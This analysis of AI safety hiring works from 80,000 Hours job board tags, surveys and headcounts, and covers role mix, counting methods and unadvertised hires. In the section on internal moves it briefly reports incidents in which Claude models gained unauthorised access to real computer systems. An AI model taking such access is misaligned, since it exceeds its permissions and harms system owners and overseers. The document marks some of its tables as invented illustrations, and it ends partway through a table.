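| Tag | Postings | Share of postings | Share of all tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% | 14.8% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% | 12.6% |
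| Operations | 702 | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Management | 512 | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| Strategy | 298 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Data | 83 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Finance | 43 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Other | 176 | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Total | 6,013 | 164.6% | 100% |

The third column adds up to 165 percent because the average posting has 1.65 tags. If every posting has one to three tags, between 32 and 65 percent of postings have more than one. The strategy figure is low partly because that tag did not exist until mid-2024. Its absence also made the operations figure too high, and the true operations share may be nearer 15 percent.

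80,000 Hours staff tag only the most important skills for each role. A finance manager needs to understand some law, for example, but the role would probably not get the legal tag. Its FAQ explains how staff choose which roles to list but not how they choose the tags. In its article on AI posting trends, 80,000 Hours says that categorising roles is difficult and that it has surely made some mistakes, but there is no known count of them.

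### Three ways to turn tags into a mix

The simplest method is to count every posting that has a given tag. By this method, 43 percent of the postings on the board have the research tag. This is the right figure for the share of jobs that need research skills, but it doesn't work in a pie chart because postings can have several tags and the slices would add up to 165 percent.

Dividing each tag's count by the total number of tags solves that problem and reduces research's share to 26 percent. But this method gives a posting with three tags three times as much weight as a posting with one tag. A fairer method would give each posting one point and split it equally among its tags, so a job in research and policy would add half a point to each. This requires the full dataset, because the published totals do not show how many tags each posting has.

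The third method combines related tags into a family and counts each posting in the family once. For engineering:

1. Add the 758 software engineering postings to the 683 in information security, which gives 1,441.
2. Subtract the 231 postings that have both tags, because step 1 counted them twice.
3. The result is 1,210 postings, or 33 percent of the board.

A year after *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs* appeared, a reader counted the software engineering and information security roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The board listed 50 roles under software engineering and 18 under information security, but only 62 different roles, so six had both tags. These six were a third of the security roles, about the same proportion as in the much larger dataset,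 although 17 of the 62 roles were outside AI.

The choice of method changes how far research is ahead:

| Family | Tags included | Postings with at least one of these tags | Share of all tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Research | 43% | 26% |
| Engineering | Software engineering, information security | 33% | 24% |
| Operations | Operations, management | 29% | 20% |
| Policy | Policy | 24% | 15% |

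The order of the families is the same in the third and last columns, but research's lead over engineering is 10 percentage points in the third and only 2 in the last. Operations ranks ahead of policy only because it includes management, and 148 of the 512 management postings are also tagged as research.

Of the 890 policy postings, 414 (47 percent) also have the research tag, so the research row is not a count of technical research jobs. Without those postings, the research family has 1,157, or 32 percent of the board, slightly fewer than engineering. This is still only an approximation, because some of the 414 jobs may involve technical work, such as designing tests for regulators to use, and some of the 1,157 may involve economics or forecasting.

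Larger families are harder to count from the published figures. For postings tagged research, software engineering or information security, adding the three tag counts and subtracting the overlap between each pair gives 2,227. This leaves out postings with all three tags, and the published counts don't include how many there are. There could be anywhere from none to 192, so the three tags together cover between 61 and 66 percent of the board.

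### The mix depends on the employer

The researcher who analysed the postings also counted tags for four types of employer. In the table, a dash means no figure is available, and "everyone else" is the total minus the four types.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | 39% | 49% |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 440 | 47% | 30% | – | – |
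| Governments and public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% | 24% | – |
| Universities and colleges | 229 | 86% | 22% | – | 20% |
| Everyone else | 1,954 | 38% | 21% | – | – |

The four types cover only 1,700 of the 3,654 postings, and little is known about the engineering jobs in the last row.

The AI companies have 18 percent of the postings but 46 percent of the information security tags. Without them, the share of postings tagged information security would fall from 19 to 12 percent. Among the companies' own postings the share is 49 percent, partly because the board lists only some of their jobs and favours security roles. The 49 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the companies' total hiring is for security.

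Britain's AI Security Institute distorts the figures for public institutions because it has 215 of the 386 postings. It looks more like a research organisation than a government department:

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| All other public institutions | 171 | 40% | 75% | 12% |

If the institute stopped hiring, the policy share of public-sector postings would rise from 55 to 75 percent without a single new policy job.

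Research and policy overlap most at universities, where 46 of the 51 policy postings also have the research tag, compared with 76 of 131 at nongovernmental organisations. A rule that put every research posting in the research family would therefore take nearly all university policy jobs, and more than half of those at nongovernmental organisations, out of the policy family. Nongovernmental organisations also account for 92 of the board's 253 outreach postings. Outreach postings are hard to place in any one of the four families, since a press officer's job is close to operations while a campaigner for new laws works on policy.

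The researcher separately analysed 349 leadership postings at 142 organisations, covering every type of employer. Only 8.6 percent were tagged as research and 2.9 percent as software engineering, compared with 52 percent for management, 36 percent for operations and 34 percent for policy. The low share tagged as research does not necessarily mean that AI safety organisations rarely want researchers as leaders.

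But the researcher chose these postings by words in their titles, such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" and "Founder". The list leaves out "lead", "principal" and "manager", which are common in the titles of people who run research teams. The board had 148 postings tagged as both research and management. The leadership group has only 30 research postings, so at least 118 of the 148 are outside it. The group does include chiefs of staff, because their title begins with "Chief".

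The tags are also incomplete. Almost half of the leadership postings lack the management tag, although most heads and directors manage people.

### When the tags themselves change

A new tag on a job board can make it look as though employers have changed what they are hiring for. Until October 2022, the 80,000 Hours job board used one "engineering" tag for both software and physical engineers. *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* reports that High Impact Engineers asked for separate tags and 80,000 Hours agreed.

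The old engineering tag was a poor guide to software jobs. According to *80k's job board has an amazing Airtable view*, a forum post apparently from before the change, filtering the board for "engineering" brought up 170 jobs, of which 75 percent had nothing to do with software, leaving about 43 that did. Comparing the old engineering tag with the new software tag could therefore show a fall of three-quarters even if the jobs themselves had not changed. The 170 jobs covered all the board's causes, and the error would probably be smaller for AI alone, because AI work needs fewer mechanical engineers.

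Even after the tags were separated, High Impact Engineers thought that a few AI safety jobs listed under physical engineering belonged under software. The separation came before the first of the 3,654 postings, so it affects only attempts to extend the series back before 2023.

The introduction of the strategy tag in mid-2024 does affect the dataset. Before then, staff gave strategy jobs the operations tag. The researcher used the AI model Claude to estimate how many of the 702 operations postings would have kept that tag under the new system. The answer was about 554, or 15.2 percent of all postings, based on the ratio of strategy to operations postings after the change. The calculation can be reconstructed:

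1. The estimate implies that about 370 of the operations postings came after the change and 332 before it.
2. After the change there were 370 operations tags and 298 strategy tags, so operations had 55 percent of the two combined.
3. Applying 55 percent to the earlier 332 postings gives about 184.
4. Adding 184 to 370 gives 554.

On these numbers, the operations tag was on 27 percent of the board's AI postings before June 2024 and 15 percent afterwards. In a plot of the operations tag, demand for operations staff would appear to fall by nearly half, but most or all of that fall could come from the new tag.

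The researcher warned that the estimate was rough, because the balance between strategy and operations might have been different in the earlier period. The estimate also treats the two tags as alternatives, although some later postings have both. An earlier job that involved both kinds of work would have kept its operations tag, so the estimate probably removes too many postings from the operations count. A safer estimate for operations is between 15 and 19 percent.

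The best solution for a series that crosses the change is to count postings with either of the two tags as one category. This loses the distinction between strategy and operations but gives both periods nearly the same definition. To keep the distinction, someone would have to apply the new tags to the older adverts.

### A rule that two people could apply alike

A count that gives each job a single label needs a rule for the ambiguous ones. The following rule uses the duties in the advert, because titles are too inconsistent:

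1. Read only the list of duties. Ignore the title, the team's name and the employer's description of itself. If the advert has no duties, label the job "unclear".
2. Assign each duty to a family according to what it produces. Research produces findings or methods concerning AI systems. Engineering produces software or hardware, or protects them. Policy produces rules, or advice and campaigns about rules, and includes the research behind them. Operations covers everything else that keeps an organisation or programme running, including managing people, raising money and general publicity.
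3. Give the job to the family with the most duties. If there is a tie, choose whichever of the tied families appears first in the list.
4. In a separate column, note any other family that has at least a third of the duties.

The table applies the rule to five invented adverts.

| Title | Duties | Label | Also noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Design experiments on deception; analyse the results; maintain training code | Research | Engineering |
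| Policy researcher | Study licensing schemes; write briefings for legislators; organise a workshop | Policy | Operations |
| Research manager | Coach researchers; plan project timelines; suggest new experiments | Operations | Research |
| Chief of staff | Prepare board meetings; run recruitment; answer a government consultation | Operations | Policy |
| Security engineer | Build access controls; monitor for intrusions; study new attacks on AI models | Engineering | Research |

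If the first advert had two duties about maintaining code and one about experiments, the research engineer role would count as engineering. Some research managers would object to the operations label, but the last column records their research work. The rule's main weakness is that adverts do not list duties in proportion to the time they take. A research job could be labelled operations if its advert used four bullet points to describe paperwork that takes one afternoon.

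To test the rule, two people should independently apply it to the same random sample of postings. This table gives invented results for 100 postings, with the first person's labels in the rows and the second person's in the columns.

| | Research | Engineering | Policy | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| Engineering | 4 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Policy | 3 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
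| Operations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 26 | 20 | 16 | 100 |

The two people agree on the 77 postings along the diagonal. Some of that agreement would happen even if they labelled at random. The first person uses "research" 40 percent of the time and the second 38 percent, so by chance they would both choose it for about 15 percent of postings (0.40 × 0.38). Adding the results of the same calculation for the other three families gives a chance agreement of 28 percent.

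Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.77 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. The 77 percent agreement rate is based on only 100 postings, so it has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A sample of several hundred would be better.

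The two people labelled 23 of the 100 jobs differently, but their totals for each family differ by at most two postings. Two published counts can therefore show almost the same mix even when many individual jobs are labelled differently. The disagreements would matter more when measuring, for instance, how long research jobs stay open, because each person would be measuring a different set of jobs.

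Ten of the 23 disagreements are between research and engineering, so the distinction between those two labels is the part of the rule to rewrite first. The two people could agree, for example, that building a tool for a single experiment counts as research and maintaining one that several teams use counts as engineering. They should then test the new wording on fresh postings, because they will already have discussed the old ones.

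## How the mix of roles changed from 2019 to 2026

No known count breaks down AI safety jobs by role for any year from 2019 to 2022. The evidence from those years is a few saved vacancy lists, rough headcounts, and surveys in which leaders said what kinds of people they needed. Postings on the 80,000 Hours job board have skillset tags from 2023 onward, but the only published counts of those tags combine three years.

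The roles employers say they need may not match their job postings or staff numbers. For example, an employer that finds engineers easily may hire many of them and never report a shortage.

### Vacancy lists from 2019 and 2022

In February 2019 the 80,000 Hours board listed 235 vacancies across all causes, and 80,000 Hours' *Find your highest impact role* (2019) highlighted 15 of them. Three were at organisations that worked mainly on AI: a senior project manager at MIRI, a recruiter and events specialist at OpenAI, and a research software engineer at DeepMind. Two more were at organisations that covered AI among other risks: an executive assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute and a project manager for grants at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Four of the five were in operations or project management. Staff picked the highlights to interest readers, so they are not a fair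 sample, but they show that the field was already advertising operations jobs.

Two spreadsheets survive from 2022. One is a job board, no longer maintained, that lists 29 vacancies added between mid-March and the end of April. All 29 are operations or support jobs, such as office manager and recruiter, so the board probably never covered other roles. Eighteen are at AI companies or AI safety organisations, including six at Anthropic.

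The other spreadsheet, the list behind *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, includes only technical jobs. Eight of them were at Anthropic, including two for research engineers and one for a security engineer. Neither spreadsheet shows the mix of roles across the field, but together they suggest that Anthropic was advertising nearly as many operations jobs as technical ones in 2022. Different people compiled the two lists, and either may be missing some adverts.

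The technical list also shows which OpenAI jobs were on the 80,000 Hours board. The board had two of the first 11, both for engineers who worked on research. It left out jobs for a product manager, a visual designer and several software engineers. The board therefore made it look as if OpenAI was hiring mostly for research that year.

It may still be possible to count AI postings by role for 2022 from a complete copy of the board's public table, which at the time had columns for publication date, main problem area and role type.

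### What leaders said they needed in 2019

The best-documented survey from the early years was about effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety. In summer 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours surveyed people invited to the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of senior staff from the movement's organisations. Of the 56 recipients, 33 answered. Each chose up to six kinds of talent that the movement would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that their own organisation would need. Rethink Charity (2019) published the most common answers as percentages of all choices. A dash means no figure is available.

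| Kind of talent | For the movement | For their own organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Government and policy | 12.9% | – |
| Management | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | about 7% | about 7% |
| Generalist research | – | 9.4% |
| Operations | – | 8.9% |

The percentages look small because each person could make six choices. Respondents made 351 choices across the two questions, and the percentages are consistent with 171 of these being for the movement and 180 for respondents' own organisations. If so, 22 of the 33 respondents thought the movement needed more people with government and policy skills, 21 chose management, and about 12 chose AI expertise. For their own organisations, 17 chose generalist research and 16 chose operations.

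Only one respondent worked at MIRI and one at DeepMind, compared with six at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a comment on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*, which reports the results, its author said that people focused on the long-term future made up a larger share of the event than of the movement as a whole. Many of these people would have cared about AI, but the survey answers don't show which needs were for AI work.

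Leaders also tended to see a greater need for policy experts in the movement than in their own organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), government and policy experts got 23 votes as a need of the movement and 6 as a need of respondents' own organisations. Many of the policy jobs leaders had in mind may have been in government departments or think tanks, so a strong stated need did not necessarily lead to more postings at the organisations surveyed.

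### Skills, employers and experience from 2023

80,000 Hours published a chart in early 2025 showing the most popular skill tags on its AI job postings over the previous two years. Research was the most common throughout. Policy rose after mid-2023 and remained high in 2024. Outreach was the least common of the tags shown, though legal and finance tags are even rarer in the full dataset.

80,000 Hours gives two possible reasons why nonprofits posted the most AI jobs for most of this period. As a nonprofit, it may find and assess jobs at other nonprofits more easily. It also expects companies and governments to do too little about AI risk, which would leave more of the useful work to nonprofits. Only the second reason would make the nonprofits' lead a real feature of the field rather than a result of how 80,000 Hours finds and assesses jobs.

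A change in who is hiring can change the mix of roles. On the board, 55 percent of postings from public institutions have the policy tag, compared with 14 percent of those from AI companies. If public institutions' share of the board rose by 10 percentage points and AI companies' share fell by the same amount, the share of all postings with the policy tag would rise by about 4 points, even if no employer changed the mix of roles it was hiring for. The shift from OpenAI to Google DeepMind that 80,000 Hours noticed probably had less effect, since both are AI companies.

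Most AI postings were for people with one to four years of experience (which 80,000 Hours calls junior) or five to nine years (mid-career). These two groups also grew the most as the total increased. There were fewer entry-level and senior postings, though there were somewhat more senior ones in 2024 than in the first half of 2023. In the June 2026 snapshot, 46 percent of roles had senior titles, but a "senior" engineering job that requires five years' experience would be mid-career on the 80,000 Hours scale, so this figure does not mean that employers have since raised their requirements.

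Nobody seems to have published year-by-year tag counts since that chart. The researcher who analysed the 3,654 postings hopes to repeat the analysis after a year, but splitting the existing dataset by year would give results sooner.

### Research

Research had the most postings throughout the chart covering 2023 to early 2025, and 43 percent of postings in the three years to March 2026 are tagged as research. That share could have fallen in the final year, which the three-year figure would not show. The tag also covers policy research, which may have grown while technical research did not.

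Technical staff made up a smaller share of the field in the 2025 headcount than in the 2022 one. This group includes both researchers and engineers, and no headcount tracks the two separately over time.

Employers' descriptions of the researchers they want have changed more clearly. In 2019 leaders asked for "generalist researchers", without mentioning seniority. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. The "research lead" they described is a recognised expert who can take a project from the first question to publication. BlueDot combined several organisations' answers into each profile and gave no numbers. It also used the article to promote its own course as a way into the field.

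The researcher who analysed the job board also reviewed writing on hiring needs published up to late April 2026. The researcher estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and concluded that junior researchers are plentiful, senior researchers who could supervise them are scarce, and research managers are especially hard to find. MATS Research found a similar shortage in its interviews. These sources are not fully independent, because the review relies on both MATS and BlueDot. The researcher had been in the field for only four months and warned that a few organisations had written most of the available material.

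Employers can be short of senior researchers and still be hiring junior ones. If 2,000 fellows look for work and employers hire 200 of them, juniors will seem plentiful because 1,800 are left without jobs. Fellowships could be growing much faster than junior or senior jobs.

### Engineering and security

The evidence of change is weaker for engineering than for the other three families. 80,000 Hours did not mention a trend in software engineering or information security in its comments on the chart. About a third of the postings from 2023 to 2026 have at least one of these tags, but that figure combines all three years, so it doesn't show whether the share changed.

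A reader's count of engineering jobs on the board, made about a year after the 2022 technical list, provides a rough earlier figure:

1. Of the 62 software engineering and security jobs that the reader found, 45 were in AI.
2. The board was adding an average of 63 AI postings a month in 2023, and postings stayed up for an average of 1.6 to 2 months. It therefore had about 100 to 125 live AI postings on a typical day.
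3. The 45 engineering jobs would have been 36 to 45 percent of them.

This is slightly more than the average of one third for the three years, so engineering's share of the board probably hasn't risen much and may have fallen. The comparison is weak because the number of live postings is an estimate and engineering jobs may stay up longer than others.

Security's share of the family may have grown. At Anthropic, one of the eight technical jobs on the 2022 list was in security, whereas 45.5 percent of the company's postings on the board since March 2023 have the security tag. Most of that difference could arise because the board disproportionately lists security jobs at AI companies. The April 2026 review provides some other support. It cites a 2023 survey in which respondents often named information security experts as a particular need, and says that few programmes train people for this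 work.

Software engineers were not among the most wanted people in the 2019 leaders' survey, probably because the effective altruism movement already had plenty. Rethink Charity asked 1,206 people in the movement which areas they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in. Software engineering was the most common, at 27 percent, while only 13 people, or 1 percent, had that much experience in technical AI safety. An AI safety organisation could therefore have advertised several software jobs in 2019 without reporting a shortage of engineers.

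By the time of its interviews, BlueDot described a need for engineers who could turn vague requirements into working systems with little supervision. This suggests that employers had become more demanding, though they may not have been hiring more engineers.

### Policy

The rise in policy postings after mid-2023 is the clearest change on the board. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career ranking, which may have led staff to search harder for policy jobs and to more readily tag jobs that combined policy with research as policy.

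Some of the growth must have been real, because the British and American government institutes were new employers in November 2023. The British institute posted 84 jobs with the policy tag by March 2026, about 9 percent of all policy postings in the dataset. 80,000 Hours found that government jobs briefly outnumbered nonprofit jobs in early 2024, soon after the institutes opened. A new career ranking would probably have led staff to add policy jobs at nonprofits and think tanks too, so it doesn't easily explain why government jobs overtook nonprofit jobs.

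Policy postings began to increase before the institutes existed, so the institutes cannot explain the first part of the rise. Governments and policy organisations may have been responding to the attention AI received that year. But the earliest months of the rise are also the closest to the change in ranking, which makes them the most likely to reflect a change in how staff searched.

Staff estimates, which do not depend on the 80,000 Hours board, also support the view that policy work grew. Even on the most cautious comparison, the non-technical share of staff rose from 30 to 39 percent between 2022 and 2025, though non-technical work includes other jobs besides policy. The change in ranking probably made the growth on the board look larger or more sudden than it was.

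A fixed panel of employers that were already posting policy jobs before mid-2023 could help settle how much larger.

Leaders wanted policy experts before the rise in postings, choosing them in the surveys of 2017 and 2019. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (2024), which also covered the whole effective altruism movement, again listed government and policy expertise among the most valued skills. The organisers of the 2024 meeting chose attendees with a particular focus on the movement's public image and funding, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

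In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which focused on AI, 38 leaders of organisations that work on making advanced AI go well named people with policy experience among the hardest to find. They also had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. According to 80,000 Hours, one to three years of policy experience was often enough, so the shortage wasn't limited to people with long careers in government.

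The April 2026 review reports a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both policy and the technology. This finding relies partly on unpublished data, and the review's author was less certain about policy than about any other area because policy organisations publish so little about their hiring. Many of their jobs require a particular citizenship or residence in Washington or Brussels, so the number of people interested in AI policy is a poor guide to how many could fill a given post.

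### Operations and management

Operations was the greatest need in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), in which leaders said their own organisations would most need generalist researchers and people with experience in operations or management. A year later, operations had fallen to sixth place, the largest drop of any skill. After adjusting the 2018 figures for the different number of respondents, the Centre for Effective Altruism found that leaders chose operations 16 fewer times across the two questions.

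The Centre for Effective Altruism suggested that the movement might have begun to close the gap in operations. However, more respondents named operations as a need of their own organisation than as a need of the movement. They may have known about their own difficulties and assumed that other employers were doing better. Either way, the fall in stated need was not evidence of fewer operations jobs. The 2022 spreadsheet listed 18 at AI organisations alone.

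For the years from 2023, counting the operations and strategy tags together gives the best comparison:

1. Before June 2024, about 332 of the board's 1,210 AI postings had the operations tag, or 27 percent.
2. After that date, about 370 of 2,440 had the operations tag and 298 had the strategy tag. If no posting had both, that makes 668, which is also 27 percent.
3. Some postings did have both. That pair is missing from the published list of the most common tag combinations, and the smallest pair on the list has 104 postings. The overlap is therefore probably no more than about 100, which would leave at least 564 postings, or 23 percent.

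The combined share therefore either held steady or fell slightly, much less than the drop from 27 to 15 percent in the operations tag alone. The number of postings still grew, from about 23 a month to between 26 and 31. These figures depend on a rough split of the operations tags between the two periods, so a small change in share could easily be an error. No headcount shows how many operations staff the field had in 2019 or has now.

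Employers have recently gone back to describing a shortage of operations staff. Chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026), published by Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. It reports that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, whereas many other jobs attract five or fewer among hundreds of applicants. Both organisations were advertising a new residency for these other roles, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

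Kairos and Constellation think that people from outside AI safety can usually do finance, legal and similar jobs, but that jobs such as programme management require a good knowledge of the field. For the latter, they favour training capable junior people who are already committed to AI safety.

*AI safety is maturing*, based on interviews at eight organisations, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Several people interviewed thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, employers could fill more operations jobs by recruiting experienced people from other fields, though Kairos and Constellation's view implies that such people would miss opportunities that someone with deeper knowledge of the field would notice. Neither source compared how the two groups performed after they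 were hired.

### Why hard to fill does not mean numerous

Survey answers about shortages can't be used to estimate the mix of jobs. Suppose that in one year employers advertise 100 research jobs and 10 chief of staff jobs, and fill 98 of the research jobs but only 5 of the chief of staff jobs. Leaders would say that chiefs of staff are much harder to find, since half of those searches failed compared with 2% of the research searches, even though there were ten times as many research jobs.

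If a training programme then produced enough good candidates, employers could fill all 10 chief of staff jobs the next year. The shortage would disappear from the survey, but the number of jobs advertised would be the same. Something similar could explain the results for operations in 2018 and 2019.

Kairos and Constellation distinguish how scarce a type of worker is from how many there are. They call generalists the tightest constraint on the field but estimate that only a few hundred people do non-research work, compared with a few thousand researchers. Their figure for researchers is higher than the estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents for the whole field in 2025, perhaps because it includes academics or research fellows.

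A stated need for staff may not become an opening. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, notes that organisations can believe more people should work on a problem without having enough managers to take them on. Several leaders said much the same in the 2019 survey. In its written comments, management and the capacity to train new staff were by far the most common constraints. One leader said their organisation would hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Hiring one research manager there might have led to several new research postings.

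### Direction of change by role family

The table shows which way each family's share of AI safety jobs probably moved. A family whose share fell may still have more jobs, because the total number of postings grew. The confidence ratings apply only to the period since 2023, because confidence is low for every family before then.

| Role family | 2019 to 2022 | 2023 to 2026 | Best evidence | Confidence |
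|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Unknown | Largest family by tag; change in share unknown | 80,000 Hours' chart to early 2025 and the three-year tag counts | High for its rank, low for any change |
| Engineering | Unknown | Probably steady or down; security may have grown | A reader's count of live jobs compared with the three-year tag counts | Low |
| Policy | Unknown; leaders already wanted more policy experts | Up from mid-2023 into 2024, then unknown | 80,000 Hours' chart, new government institutes and staff estimates | Medium for direction, low for size |
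| Operations | Unknown; stated need fell in 2019 | Steady or slightly down | Operations and strategy tags counted together | Low to medium |

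## Jobs that are never advertised or never listed

Most of the evidence on how the mix of roles changed comes from adverts that 80,000 Hours staff found and chose to list on their job board. Many jobs are never listed there. An employer can move someone from another team, hire a person its staff already know, or create a job for a particular candidate. It can also advertise somewhere the board's staff don't look. Nobody has measured across the field which jobs are most often missed for each of these reasons, so the table gives a best guess.

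| How the employer fills the job | Role families it hides most | Levels it hides most | An opening in the official sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves an existing employee | Engineering, including security, at frontier labs | Mid-career and senior | No |
| Hires through a referral or from a fellowship | Research | Junior (fellowships) and senior (referrals) | Only if the employer was already looking |
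| Creates the job for one person | Research leadership and senior operations | Senior | Probably not |
| Advertises where the board's staff don't look | Policy, and all families at new organisations | Any | Yes |

### Safety jobs that go to a lab's own engineers

The best evidence on internal moves comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS found that frontier labs rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety research into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems and standards. Research jobs at the labs are more open to outsiders, especially people with particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

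In a recent example, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was seconding 150 of its product engineers to work mainly on security. By comparison, the 80,000 Hours board listed about 115 Anthropic security postings in the three years to March 2026. The two figures are not equivalent, because a secondment can be temporary and one advert can lead to several hires.

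Internal moves can also make postings misleading. If Anthropic recruited replacements for those 150 engineers, its hiring page would list more product jobs while its security work was growing.

### Referrals and fellowships

According to MATS Research, a candidate's biggest advantage is having already worked with someone at the organisation. A strong endorsement from a trusted colleague also counts for more than credentials, interviews or publications. Supervisors are scarce, so organisations prefer people who they already know will need little help.

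Employers may still advertise jobs they fill this way. An employer might advertise a job for six weeks and then choose somebody its staff have worked with. The posting count is then right, though outsiders had a smaller chance than the advert suggested. The count misses the job only if the employer doesn't advertise because it already has a candidate.

Fellowships make that easier, because they give employers months to watch people work. More than 35 percent of past fellows in Anthropic's programme later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. A job board may list the fellowship as one entry-level posting and never list the permanent jobs that follow. The June 2026 snapshot, in which only 6 percent of roles were open to early-career applicants, may therefore somewhat overstate how scarce junior research jobs are. However, applicants have to win a place on the fellowship before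 they can get one of these unlisted jobs.

The number of unadvertised hires could be large. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. If host organisations hired 5 percent of them without advertising, that would be 100 to 125 jobs, compared with an estimate of roughly 350 hires a year between 2022 and 2025. The 5 percent is invented for illustration, and no known source gives the real figure.

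Some employers that MATS Research interviewed said three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. Others suggested four-week trials used only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Either longer fellowships or short hiring trials would give employers less reason to advertise junior research jobs.

The interviews can't show what share of jobs go to people the employer already knows. MATS Research chose the organisations and describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. It held fewer interviews about governance, but they gave similar results, suggesting that candidates need direct experience of government and relationships across party lines, which they mostly get through mentors and internships.

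Headhunters also bring in candidates. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that its headhunters generated 647 "strong new leads" in the fourth quarter, meaning people whom a hiring manager contacted and had not previously known about. Employers may also have advertised some of these jobs.

### Jobs created for one person

In a forum comment, 80,000 Hours staff member Brenton listed "roles you design yourself" among the things the job board leaves out. A typical case might be a funder who would pay a respected researcher to start a new team. That job would exist only if the researcher accepted it, so there would never be a vacancy to advertise.

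Senior people get most of these jobs, since few employers would build a position around a recent graduate. Founders are the extreme case.

Jobs can also go unadvertised when a contractor joins the staff. Two of the six people whom 80,000 Hours recently hired for its podcast team were long-time contractors. The organisation could have advertised those positions, but it already knew who would do the work. An AI safety nonprofit can hire a freelance engineer or events organiser in the same way, so some mid-level jobs go unlisted as well.

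### Adverts that the board's staff don't see

Brenton also said that the board was missing many opportunities at early-stage organisations. A new nonprofit may announce its first jobs on its founder's social media account or in a group chat, before it has a vacancies page. These omissions affect every role family, but perhaps operations most, because a small organisation often needs an office manager or a chief of staff early on.

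The gap is larger for policy jobs. When the board had 161 roles under its AI policy filter, Brenton said that it still left out most of the relevant ones. For example, none of the 161 was for a congressional staffer. Someone who advises a senator on AI can affect the law more than many people at think tanks, but few congressional offices would describe the job as AI policy, and curators would have to follow hundreds of offices to find it. The policy share of postings therefore probably understates policy work on AI, unless one counts only jobs at specialist organisations.

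Automated counts have a similar gap for employers without readable hiring feeds, such as GovAI.

### Hires without a vacancy in the wider economy

No one has measured how many AI safety hires happen without a vacancy, but there is a measurement for the American economy. It starts from the 41.6 percent of hires that were made at workplaces that had just reported no openings. Some of these jobs opened and closed within the month, and others never had a vacancy.

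To separate the two, Davis and colleagues built a model in which employers open new vacancies every day and fill a constant share of their vacancies per day. They estimated both rates from the survey data for up to 111 groups of workplaces, divided by size, staff turnover and broad industry. In the model, vacancies that opened and closed between surveys explain hires equal to 27.4 percent of the total. That leaves a remainder:

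41.6 − 27.4 = 14.2 percent of all hires

The economists think the most natural explanation is that many hires never involve a vacancy as the survey defines it, although the model could also be wrong about some workplaces. In an earlier version of the paper, Davis and colleagues put the share at more than 1 in 6. They also cite a 1982 survey in which 20 percent of new hires involved no formal vacancy and no recruiting time.

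If 14 to 20 percent of AI safety hires were made without a vacancy, they would make up about 50 to 70 of the estimated 350 a year. The number of unadvertised hires could be higher, because the American survey counts word-of-mouth recruiting as a vacancy. Hires without an advert must therefore be more common than hires without a vacancy. The number could also be lower, because some of the American hires are casual, such as unskilled workers taken on for the day, and these have no equivalent in AI safety.

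The share of jobs that are never advertised also varies between employers. Davis and colleagues note that laws and regulations require governments to run a formal search for the vast majority of hires. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore probably advertises nearly all its jobs, whereas a nonprofit can offer a job to a former fellow without advertising it. As a result, postings may overstate the government's share of hiring.

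### Why 20.8 percent is not a coverage rate

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about how useful its job board was for finding candidates, and 45 gave usable answers. At those 45, applicants from the board made up about 20.8 percent of top candidates. This figure is a share of candidates, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs that the board lists.

Two invented employers show the difference. Each advertises 10 jobs and has five top candidates for each one.

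| | Jobs advertised | Jobs on the board | Top candidates | Top candidates from the board | Board's share of top candidates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
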